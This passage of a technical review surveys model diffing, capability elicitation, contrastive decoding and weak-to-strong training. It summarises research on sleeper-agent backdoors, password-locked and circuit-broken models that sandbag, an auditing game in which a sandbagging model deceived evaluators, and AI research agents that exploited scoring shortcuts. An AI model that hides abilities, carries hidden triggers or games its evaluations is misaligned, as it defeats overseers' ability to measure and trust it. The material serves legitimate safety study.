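Suppose an article about Manhattan contains the words "New York". A bigram model gives "York" a probability of 0.9 because the previous word is "New". The target model also uses the subject of the article and gives it 0.95. The difference in loss is only 0.08 bits, which an evaluator would probably overlook. In text sampled from the bigram model, "New York" is as likely to follow words about sheep and rugby as words about Manhattan. If the target then gives "York" a probability of only 0.3, its loss is 1.6 bits higher than the bigram model's. This larger difference makes it easier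 to see that the target relies on the subject.

This advantage matters most when an evaluator already has a component or feature to test, because ablating a useful component raises the loss on natural text whether its function is old or new. An evaluator can partly distinguish old functions from new ones using only natural text, by checking whether ablation makes the target's predictions more like the reference's. But this check is less informative where old and new clues agree.

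The drawback is that the target has to process unnatural input, which brings the problems of adaptation and recognition. A difference that appears only on bigram text may also have little practical importance. Using natural contexts and taking only the next token from the reference avoids the unnatural input, but the clues then agree as often as they do in natural text, which removes much of the advantage.

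### Could the two approaches work together?

A sensible approach would be to combine the two methods, using direct comparison to find candidate features and the weaker model's text to test them. A crosscoder produces thousands of supposedly exclusive features, too many to examine by hand. An evaluator could remove each one from the target and measure the loss on natural text and on the weaker model's text. Features whose removal raised the loss only on natural text would be the best candidates for new abilities. None of these diffing studies did this. Xia and colleagues' subtraction experiment combined the two ideas differently, using the difference between two models' predictions to generate the text.

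The study of activation differences ran a similar test on other texts, replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference with the original model's values. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models. On ordinary text, it fell in two models and rose slightly in the third. In the two-by-two comparison described earlier, a rise on one text and a fall on the other would suggest a new capability. Here the pattern came from a constant bias towards one subject, so an evaluator who saw it would still have to rule out overfitting.

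Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, came closest to a combined design. They studied "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. They started with a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model with ordinary data, then retrained it along two routes. On one route they introduced the sleeper agent's training data and then the sleeper agent itself, and on the other they reversed the order. They looked for features that changed a lot in the second step of both routes, because these should depend on both the new model and the new data.

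In one experiment, 169 features met this condition. Claude judged 12 per cent of them relevant to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample. But when the researchers repeated this with an ordinary model in place of the sleeper agent, the share was 17 per cent, so the new data alone had produced features that looked relevant. Most of the ordinary model's features responded to single words instead of the wider context, and they had changed less than the sleeper agent's. Activating them never produced the sleeper agent's behaviour.

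An evaluator could adapt this design by using an early and a late checkpoint as the two models, and the early checkpoint's text and natural text as the two kinds of data. A feature that changed only when the late checkpoint was paired with natural text might reflect something learned between the two checkpoints. But the control experiment suggests that this would produce many false positives, because natural and machine-made text differ in many ways unrelated to new abilities.

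## How does this relate to drawing out a model's full abilities?

A model that scores badly on a test may lack the ability, or the test may have failed to draw it out. Capability elicitation means prompting, training or steering a model to get its best performance. Evaluators need it most for dangerous abilities, because developers decide how to release a model based partly on what it failed to do. Testing a model on a weaker model's text may suggest which abilities to look for, but it can't replace elicitation.

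### What a low score leaves open

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it responds well to typical examples of a task, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate like a professional, but couldn't include a French–English dictionary, because that would supply the ability. Successful elicitation shows that a model has an ability, but failure doesn't show that it lacks one, because nobody can try every prompt.

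*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a score reported without its elicitation method describes only a test set-up. It cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which better elicitation made a much larger difference on some multi-step tasks than changing the model version.

Training usually draws out more of a model's abilities than prompting does, but it can also teach the model something new. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that a model with a latent ability and a model without it can start with the same score, and training can improve both. It proposes measuring how many bits of information about the task that training stores in the weights. Drawing out a latent ability may take very little training, so a large improvement after a few examples suggests that the model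 already had the ability.

The comparison with reference text doesn't require anyone to name a task, but it can't distinguish a general skill, such as the copying rule in the two-bit example, from a memorised list. Elicitation can tell the two apart once the evaluator has some idea what to ask for.

### Weak text can hide an ability

Models partly imitate the quality of what they read, as the experiments with buggy code showed, so poor output after weak text is not evidence that a model lacks an ability. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (O'Brien and Lewis, 2023) measured this effect on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model solved 51.2 per cent of them after reading correct worked examples, but only 41.3 per cent after reading incorrect solutions written by the 7-billion-parameter version.

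The large model kept most of its ability, however, while the small model solved only 10.7 per cent even with correct examples. Leaving the reasoning out of the examples reduced the large model's score to 13.5 per cent, a far larger drop than wrong reasoning caused. An evaluator who suspects that a model has an ability that it fails to show after weak text should therefore test it again after good text and with room to reason.

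### Using a weaker model to improve a stronger one

Contrastive decoding is a way of generating text that favours words the strong model finds much more likely than the weak one does. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, introduced it to reduce repetition and rambling, which are worse in small models. With *f* as the target and *M* as the reference, the score of a token *t* in context *c* is

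score(*t*) = log₂ [ *f*(*t* | *c*) / *M*(*t* | *c*) ] if *f*(*t* | *c*) ≥ α · maxᵤ *f*(*u* | *c*), and −∞ otherwise.

The condition is a plausibility cutoff. Li and colleagues set α to 0.1, so the target must give a token at least a tenth of the probability it gives its most likely token. A search then looks for the continuation with the highest total score. Xia and colleagues' subtraction rule did roughly the reverse, favouring the small model.

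Suppose a biography has mentioned Paris several times, and the next sentence begins "In 1920 she moved to":

| Next word | Target | Reference | Score before cutoff | Passes the cutoff of 0.045? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.45 | 0.60 | −0.42 | Yes |
| Geneva | 0.15 | 0.03 | 2.32 | Yes |
| xylem | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 | 9.97 | No |

Contrastive decoding picks "Geneva", although the target gives "Paris" three times the probability. Without the cutoff, it would pick "xylem". In a real case, the target gave the junk token "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion, but that was roughly 40,000 times what the small model gave it. Removing the cutoff reduced a measure of similarity to human text from 0.92 to 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1.

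The cutoff also preserves easy predictions. Given the first half of the word "unicorn", both models assigned the correct ending a probability of about 99 per cent, so it scored almost zero. The method still chose it because no other token passed the cutoff.

On average, human judges rated text from contrastive decoding as more coherent than text from nucleus sampling 2.6 times as often as the reverse. Pairing the largest target model with the smallest neural reference gave the best results. But using a trigram model as the reference reduced the similarity score to 0.73, which Li and colleagues attribute to the trigram model making different mistakes from the large model. An n-gram model is therefore a poor reference for contrastive decoding, even if it is useful for finding new abilities.

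O'Brien and Lewis applied the idea to reasoning with a softer formula. A model produces a raw score for each token, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. They kept the cutoff and combined the logits as

(1 + β) · target logit − β · reference logit,

with β usually set to 0.5. Before the cutoff, this makes a token's probability proportional to *f* · (*f*/*M*)^β. They used the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA as the target and a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the reference:

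| Test | Ordinary score | With contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 51.0 | 56.8 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 33.3 | 36.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 84.2 | 87.4 |
| SVAMP (simpler word problems) | 69.1 | 67.8 |
| MATH (harder problems) | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 58.4 | 57.6 |
| OpenBookQA (factual recall) | 60.0 | 57.8 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 72.2 | 69.9 |

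The gains on GSM8K depended on letting the model write out its reasoning. O'Brien and Lewis read the answers to 100 problems and found slightly fewer missing steps and misunderstandings with contrastive decoding, but arithmetic errors rose from 4 to 8. Wrong answers fell only from 54 to 52, so this is weak evidence about why the method helps. Contrastive decoding sometimes made smaller target models worse. The 30-billion-parameter model, for example, fell from 66.4 to 62.8 per cent on a test of common sense.

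The decline in factual recall counts against the idea that contrastive decoding brings out whatever the strong model has learned. Collado-Montañez and colleagues found that factual recall improves particularly steeply with model size, so it should have been among the abilities that benefited most. Perhaps when the strong model is uncertain about a fact, several wrong answers pass the cutoff and the formula favours those to which the small model gives the lowest probability. The decline shows that a large difference between two models' predictions is not a reliable sign of a useful ability.

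Early checkpoints also worked as references. The large model scored 57.0 on GSM8K when the reference was a 7-billion-parameter model 10 per cent of the way through training. When the reference was the fully trained version of that model, the score fell to 49.9, below the large model's ordinary score, presumably because the reference had learned too much of what the large model needed.

Some later versions don't need a separate weak model. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of text generation methods, describes one that weakens the target model itself by switching off random parts of it or storing its weights less precisely. Another compares a model before and after researchers edit facts in it.

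### Amplifying the effects of training

The same arithmetic can bring out rare behaviour. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) compares a model before and after a stage of training and samples from

logits after + α · (logits after − logits before).

Rearranged, this is (1 + α) times the new logits minus α times the old ones. It is O'Brien and Lewis's formula with an earlier version of the model as the reference and no cutoff. Even a small α can have a large effect because it applies to every token. If training doubled the odds of a token relative to its alternatives, setting α to 0.3 multiplies those odds by a further 1.23. Over 20 such tokens, this compounds to a factor of 64.

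Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, tested this in three ways. In one test, it fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on medical advice, 5 per cent of which was bad. When a user complained about her husband, about 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful with ordinary sampling and 1 in 30 with amplification. In another test, on a sleeper agent, the hidden behaviour appeared without its trigger 1 time in 5,000 before amplification and 1 in 50 with it.

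The remaining experiment concerned a model that refused a harmful request before a stage of reinforcement learning but complied 1 time in 100 afterwards. After 5 per cent of this training, ordinary sampling produced no compliance in 50,000 attempts, while amplified sampling produced it 1 time in 25. Amplified sampling revealed a real change early, but greatly exaggerated how often the model would comply. Goodfire recommends the method for finding behaviours, not for measuring how common they are.

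*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates the true frequency of a rare failure by reversing the effects of safety training until the failure becomes common, then extrapolating back. Over a limited range, the logarithm of the failure rate is roughly linear in the strength of this amplification. Its slope at any point equals the average rate at which the log-probabilities of the failing answers change, so one batch of answers provides both the failure rate and the slope.

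They also reweight the same failures to get a second estimate. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates found by direct sampling. For versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, about 1,000 labelled answers were enough to estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000.

*BLOOM-WILT* (2026) reports how much sampling is saved by a related method that also adjusts a model's logits. The researchers counted how many ordinary answers they needed to match one adjusted answer for the behaviour they were studying. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, this took between 11 and 898 answers, with a median of 48.5. Ordinary sampling eventually matched the adjusted answer in every case, so the method had made existing behaviours easier to find.

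These studies mostly concern what a model tends to do, such as giving harmful advice, so they don't show that amplification can draw out a difficult skill. Such a skill may need many correct steps in a row, and exaggerating every change from training could disrupt some of them.

### Models with deliberately hidden abilities

Evaluators rarely know everything a model can do, so they can't easily tell whether they have drawn out its full abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues addressed this by building password-locked models. They fine-tuned a strong model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The model's score with the password shows how much ability there is to recover.

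Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and maths, while multiple-choice exam questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one subject often recovered performance in others too. When the researchers could only mark answers right or wrong, reinforcement learning still worked if the locked model occasionally produced a good answer. It worked poorly on maths, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that was very bad at it.

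Fine-tuning may have worked so well because the lock was superficial. In a small artificial task, unlocking models that had learned to hide an ability from the start of training took two to four times as much data.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) made password-locked models harder to unlock by adding circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activity when the password is missing. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that, on programming tasks, the resulting model resisted prompting but not fine-tuning.

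Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues later tested both kinds of model in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). One circuit-broken model reached 60.8 per cent accuracy when the researchers wrote the start of its answer, but only 26.8 per cent when they gave it five worked examples. The corresponding password-locked model reached about 57 per cent with either method. An evaluator who tried only worked examples would have badly underestimated the circuit-broken model.

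Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether evaluators could tell which models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and a blue team tried to identify them. The blue team classified only one model correctly using prompting, transcripts and measurements of internal activity, and two when it also used fine-tuning.

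One sandbagger, Cedar, was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that imitated an 8-billion-parameter one unless it received a password. The red team had trained it to match the small model's full next-token probabilities. Its mistakes looked so natural that the blue team initially said it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The blue team was also 95 per cent sure that another model, Yew, was sandbagging, when Yew was just the 8-billion-parameter model with extra layers that did nothing.

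Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, although the blue team ran out of time to try it on the second. But it also raised the scores of some honest models, including a 10-point gain for the 8-billion-parameter model on one group of tasks. It raised the second sandbagger's score on a computer security task by about 35 points, while giving the model its password raised the score by only 13, so some of the gain may be unrelated to sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for removing possible sandbagging, but are more cautious about using it as proof that a model was sandbagging.

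In 2026, Finke and colleagues built harder test models, which withheld software vulnerabilities that a weaker model would probably miss. An ordinary password-locked version reported 0.7 per cent of these vulnerabilities, but 61.4 per cent after only two training steps on the weaker model's answers. The most resistant version went from 0 to 7.8 per cent, although its hidden reasoning still identified the vulnerabilities about as often as the original model's did. More training of this kind soon broke its resistance, and long training on unrelated conversations also restored normal behaviour.

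### Would the comparison find a hidden ability?

Nobody appears to have tested the reference-text comparison on a model with a hidden ability. In the closest study, Niyigaba and colleagues compared a model's attention heads under two instructions, one to answer correctly and one that encouraged wrong answers. They recorded which heads' outputs varied together over 400 exam questions and sorted the heads into groups.

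In all four models tested, attention heads had fewer strong connections within their groups during sandbagging. Ablating the heads that had lost the most connections recovered more accuracy than ablating random heads did on average. Ablating those same heads reduced accuracy under honest instructions by at most 1.25 percentage points. These results support looking inside the network for signs of suppression, but the experiments did not use text from a weaker model.

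Comparing losses would find nothing in a perfectly password-locked model, because the comparison detects only abilities that the target is using. Without the password, the target would make the same predictions as the reference, so it would have no advantage on natural text and no extra loss on reference text.

Ablation might do better. Suppose the target in the two-bit example has learned to copy, but a suppressing component makes it predict even odds unless it sees a password. Removing that component would change its losses, in bits per pair, as follows:

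| Locked target | Natural text | Reference text |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing component intact | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Suppressing component removed | 1.469 | 2.737 |

The loss falls on natural text and rises on reference text, which is the opposite of what happens when an evaluator removes a new ability. An evaluator who looked only for components that help on natural text would miss this component.

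Cedar would be a good model for testing this idea, because the UK researchers have released their models and the 8-billion-parameter model that Cedar imitates could serve as the reference. The evaluator would sample from the small model's full probabilities, starting from the openings of real documents, and measure Cedar's loss on the samples and on the original continuations. With the password, Cedar should do better than the small model on the real text and worse on the samples. If it didn't, the comparison would have failed even with Cedar unlocked.

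Next, the evaluator would remove the password and ablate Cedar's heads, looking for those whose removal lowers the loss on real text and raises it on the samples. The crucial test would be whether removing these heads improved Cedar's answers to exam questions or programming tasks more than removing random heads did. Yew would be a useful control for false alarms, since it has no hidden ability.

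The experiment could fail even if the idea is sound. The suppression might involve so many heads that removing a few has no effect, or it might depend on other parts of the network. These models are also chat assistants, so ordinary documents may not trigger the suppression the way test questions do. The evaluator should therefore repeat the comparison on written answers to questions. If the experiment succeeded, it would identify what was suppressing Cedar's abilities, but the evaluator would still need to elicit those abilities to learn what they were.

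## How does this relate to training strong models on weak supervision?

In weak-to-strong supervision, researchers train a strong model on labels or examples that a weaker model produced. Testing on reference text also gives a strong model a weaker model's output, but it measures the strong model's response without changing its weights. In both cases, the strong model may use its own knowledge or reproduce the weak model's errors.

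The question is more pressing in training, because training on a weak model's output rewards copying. No model can predict that output better than the weak model, so a strong model that minimised its loss perfectly would become a copy of the weak one. The strong model can do better than the weak one only if it does not fully minimise that loss.

### Labels from a weaker model

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, using a weak model in place of the people. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the student, on the small model's labels. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels to estimate its best possible performance, which they call the ceiling.

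If the student outperforms its supervisor, they call this weak-to-strong generalization, and they measure it by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − weak score) / (ceiling − weak score).

With a weak score of 60, a student score of 72 and a ceiling of 80, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has 1. The measure is unstable when the supervisor is close to the ceiling. In this example, one extra point for the student adds 0.05 to the PGR, but if the weak score were 78, it would add 0.5.

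Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | PGR | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks with two possible answers | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rises |
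| Finding the best first move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, but can exceed 0.4 when the two models are close | Falls |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people preferred | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Stays low |

The last result is the most worrying, because developers train chatbots using models that predict human preferences. Burns and colleagues conclude that current training methods may work poorly on systems that people can't evaluate reliably.

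### Own knowledge or copied errors?

A simple way to look for copying is to measure student–supervisor agreement, the share of test questions to which the two models give the same answer. Suppose the example above has 100 questions with two possible answers each, and the models agree on 80. Then they must both be right on 56 questions and both be wrong on 24. The student has corrected 16 of the supervisor's 40 errors, shares the other 24 and has made 4 new ones.

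Some shared errors are likely, since both models may get the same hard questions wrong. But the ceiling model gets only 20 questions wrong, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain all 24 shared errors. Whenever a student agrees with its supervisor more often than the supervisor is right, the two must share errors, because a student that was always right would agree with this supervisor on only 60 questions.

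Burns and colleagues found that agreement between student and supervisor was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students were copying some errors. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 0.05 on the preference task and 0.15 on the language tasks. But finding that moment requires correct labels, which nobody would have in the situation the experiment is meant to imitate.

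Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty learning the mistakes of smaller models, at least from limited data.

### Which errors does a student copy?

A student seems to copy the errors it can easily model. Burns and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers trained on a medium-sized model's activations for science questions. The weak classifiers used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could imitate them perfectly, and it hardly improved on them. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random to match the weak classifiers' accuracy, the student did much better than its labels, because random errors have no pattern to learn. In another test, they put the weak model's answer into every prompt, which made copying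 trivial, and the average PGR dropped from about 0.2 to 0.002.

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) presents a theory of which errors carry over from the weak model to the strong one. It treats fine-tuning as learning a linear function of features the model already has. Suppose the correct answer is *u* + *v*, where *u* and *v* are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The strong model represents both. The weak model represents *u* but not *v*, and has also picked up an irrelevant quantity *n* with the same mean and variance, so it predicts *u* + 0.5*n*.

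A student trained on these predictions learns *u*. It doesn't learn *n*, which it can't represent, or *v*, which is absent from the weak model's predictions. The average squared error is 1.25 for the weak model, 1 for the student and 0 for the ceiling, so the student removes the error caused by *n* but keeps the larger error caused by omitting *v*.

This agrees with *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), which proves a theorem for a similar setting. The theorem is that the student's error is lower than the weak model's by at least the "misfit", the student's error measured against the weak labels. Here the improvement and the misfit are both 0.25.

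In this example, *v* is the kind of new ability that testing on reference text is supposed to find, and the theory implies that weak labels are particularly bad at eliciting it. Real students may do better, because a pretrained model may already treat *u* + *v* as one familiar concept and recognise it from imperfect labels. Xue and colleagues derived a measure of the overlap between what the strong model represents and what the weak model doesn't. The measure needs no correct labels, and it predicted trends in student performance in experiments with 52 language models.

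A student can also learn new things from its supervisor. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. Students improved more on tasks where their errors had been less like the supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. Controlling for the difference in accuracy between student and supervisor weakened the correlation to −0.35.

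On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, the students were correct 71.9 per cent of the time, which shows that they were using their own knowledge. On questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, they were correct 42.2 per cent of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this second result to knowledge the students gained from the supervisor, and argue that the usual ceiling is therefore too low. Some of these correct answers may be luck, since two training runs of the same model won't get exactly the same questions wrong.

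Reference text might help to predict which of a weak model's errors a strong model will copy, but none of these studies tested this, so it is conjecture. An evaluator could show the strong model a series of natural questions with the weak model's answers and track the strong model's loss on the wrong ones. If the weak model tends to accept any long answer as correct, the strong model might notice after a few examples. The probability it assigns to such a wrong label might then rise from 10 to 70 per cent, reducing its loss from 3.3 bits to 0.5. Its loss on errors without a pattern would stay high. If so, fine-tuning should teach the strong model the predictable errors more than the patternless ones. This prediction could fail if models learn different things from a prompt than from fine-tuning.

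Ablation could test the opposite case, in which the student goes beyond its labels. An evaluator would use reference text to find components that seem to support new abilities, then remove them from the trained student. If the student's accuracy fell from 72 to about 60, its advantage over the supervisor probably depended on those abilities.

### Can better training methods help?

Burns and colleagues reduced copying by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers. Instead of the weak label alone, the student trains towards

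(1 − α) · weak label + α · student's current answer, rounded to 0 or 1.

Suppose the weak model gives "true" a probability of 0.4 and the student favours "true". With α at 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7, so the student is trained towards "true" even though the weak model favoured "false". Training on such targets raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It helped little, or did harm, when the two models were close in size.

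EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, using the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to supervise the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 datasets that could show a difference. On four others, every model was almost perfect.

Attempts to improve on this basic training mostly failed. Rewarding confidence beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. The evidence for two other changes to the loss was no stronger. Having the student relabel its own training data and then training a fresh copy on the new labels didn't consistently help. The team also trained probes on the strong model's activations and used them to make predictions, remove suspicious labels or replace labels. All three uses did worse overall than ordinary training.

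EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already draw out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. That may be true of these datasets, but later work shows it isn't true in general. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The supervisor was again a small Qwen1.5 model, the student was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the main task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

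The agents could submit as many solutions for scoring as they liked, so their methods may partly overfit the test questions. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same project, reports that the best method achieved 0.94 on new mathematics data and 0.47 on coding. The second-best achieved 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. One of the agents' methods did not significantly improve Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model.

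The conjecture about copied errors doesn't quite fit the result of one method, which had a PGR of 0.75. The method kept the half of the training examples that scored best on several measures, including how easily a classifier could predict the weak label from the strong model's activations. If strong models are more likely to copy predictable errors, favouring predictable labels might have made copying worse. The method presumably worked anyway because most of the predictable labels were correct.

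### Pretraining and the choice of tasks

Burns and colleagues give two reasons their results may be too optimistic. First, the students were trained on a great deal of human writing but never specifically to predict small models' mistakes. A future system trained on human text will probably be very good at predicting human mistakes, and so at copying them. Second, the pretraining data probably contained many questions similar to the test questions, with good answers. Abilities beyond the human level may be harder to draw out because no text demonstrates them.

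An experiment on images partly addresses the second problem. The students had learned from unlabelled pictures, and the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that was 56.6 per cent accurate. The stronger of two students reached 64.2 per cent, against a ceiling of 74.9, for a PGR of 0.42. So, at least in image classification, a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen examples of the task.

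Pretraining seems to be essential for language models to learn well from weak supervision. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used hundreds of checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo models as students. Early checkpoints failed to outperform their supervisors, but later ones succeeded, after a fairly sharp transition. This shows that the student needs prior knowledge, but it doesn't show whether that knowledge has to include examples of the task. Testing the same checkpoints on reference text could show whether the transition comes when the text first reveals a relevant new ability.

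The supervisor and student in Burns's experiments also learned from the same data, which may have made their errors more alike. EleutherAI's result shows that the effect doesn't require two models from the same family, although their training data probably overlapped. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar errors, even across developers, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

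Most of these tasks require choosing between two answers, which makes them easy to score but open to shortcuts. Wen's agents found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so they could ignore the supervisor. On coding tasks, they grouped solutions by which model had apparently written them, and used the fact that some models were right more often. The researchers disqualified such entries, but a student could learn similar shortcuts without anyone noticing, and its high score would then be weak evidence that it knew the subject.

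### Training on text that weaker models wrote

The analogy with reference text fails in most of these experiments because the student reads questions written mostly by people, and the weak model supplies only the answers. This resembles taking a single token from the reference after a natural context, so the student has no weak writer to adapt to. When a weak model writes whole solutions, the student also learns from its wording and reasoning, and each mistake becomes part of the context for what follows.

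In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) trained models on worked solutions to maths problems. They compared solutions from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with solutions from the 9-billion-parameter version, which can write three times as many with the same computation. Given three attempts per problem to the large model's one, the small model solved 11 percentage points more of the problems in the MATH collection and produced 86 per cent more distinct correct solutions per problem. But its solutions were about 7 percentage points more likely to reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

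The large model's accuracy on MATH was about 5.8 per cent higher, in relative terms, after training on the small model's solutions than after training on its own. This is weaker evidence for learning from weak supervision than it seems, because the researchers had used the answer key to remove every solution with a wrong final answer. They also sampled only from the three most likely tokens at each step, so the solutions don't represent everything the small model might write.

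Without such a filter, imitating weak text usually does harm. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, collected pairs of answers from models weaker than the Llama 3 models they wanted to improve. They trained the Llama models either to imitate the better answer in each pair or to prefer it to the worse one, which means raising its probability relative to the other's. The average scores on eight benchmarks were:

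| Training | 3-billion-parameter Llama | 8-billion-parameter Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| Imitate the better answer | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| Prefer the better answer to the worse | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Training the model to copy the weak answers made it worse, but using the same answers as one side of a comparison helped slightly. Like contrastive decoding, the comparison uses the difference between two models, but here both can be weaker than the model being improved.

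Geng and colleagues prove that this can work in a simplified setting, where each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the correct one. Suppose the cosine of this angle is 0.3 for the better teacher, 0.1 for the worse one and 0.8 for the student, giving accuracies of about 60, 53 and 80 per cent. The difference between the teachers still points slightly towards the correct direction, by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The rest of the difference is error, but with many dimensions it rarely lines up with the student's own errors, so a limited amount of training will probably improve the student.

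Training a student model to prefer one answer over another teaches it which way to change but not how far. A Llama model that normally wrote 5.9 bold headings per answer wrote 4.4 after learning to imitate answers with three headings. After learning to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, it wrote 81.1 and turned nearly every word into a heading. Training on a difference in quality doesn't always improve the student, either. An 8-billion-parameter model called Tülu got worse after learning to prefer answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from the 32-billion or 14-billion-parameter version.

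In the largest test, Geng and colleagues trained Tülu to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, about the same as with the original training data (63.0), which relied on much stronger models. However, the larger Qwen model was not weaker than Tülu in every respect. It scored 63.1 on MATH, about twice Tülu's original 31.2, so Tülu's rise to 42.6 may be partly due to having a better teacher. More than a third of the overall improvement also came from a single benchmark that rates chatbot answers, where style can matter as much as ability. Llama teachers produced a smaller overall gain but a clearer example of learning from weaker models. On school-level maths problems, Tülu improved from 76.0 to 81.5 per cent after learning from a pair of Llama models, the better of which scored 75.7.
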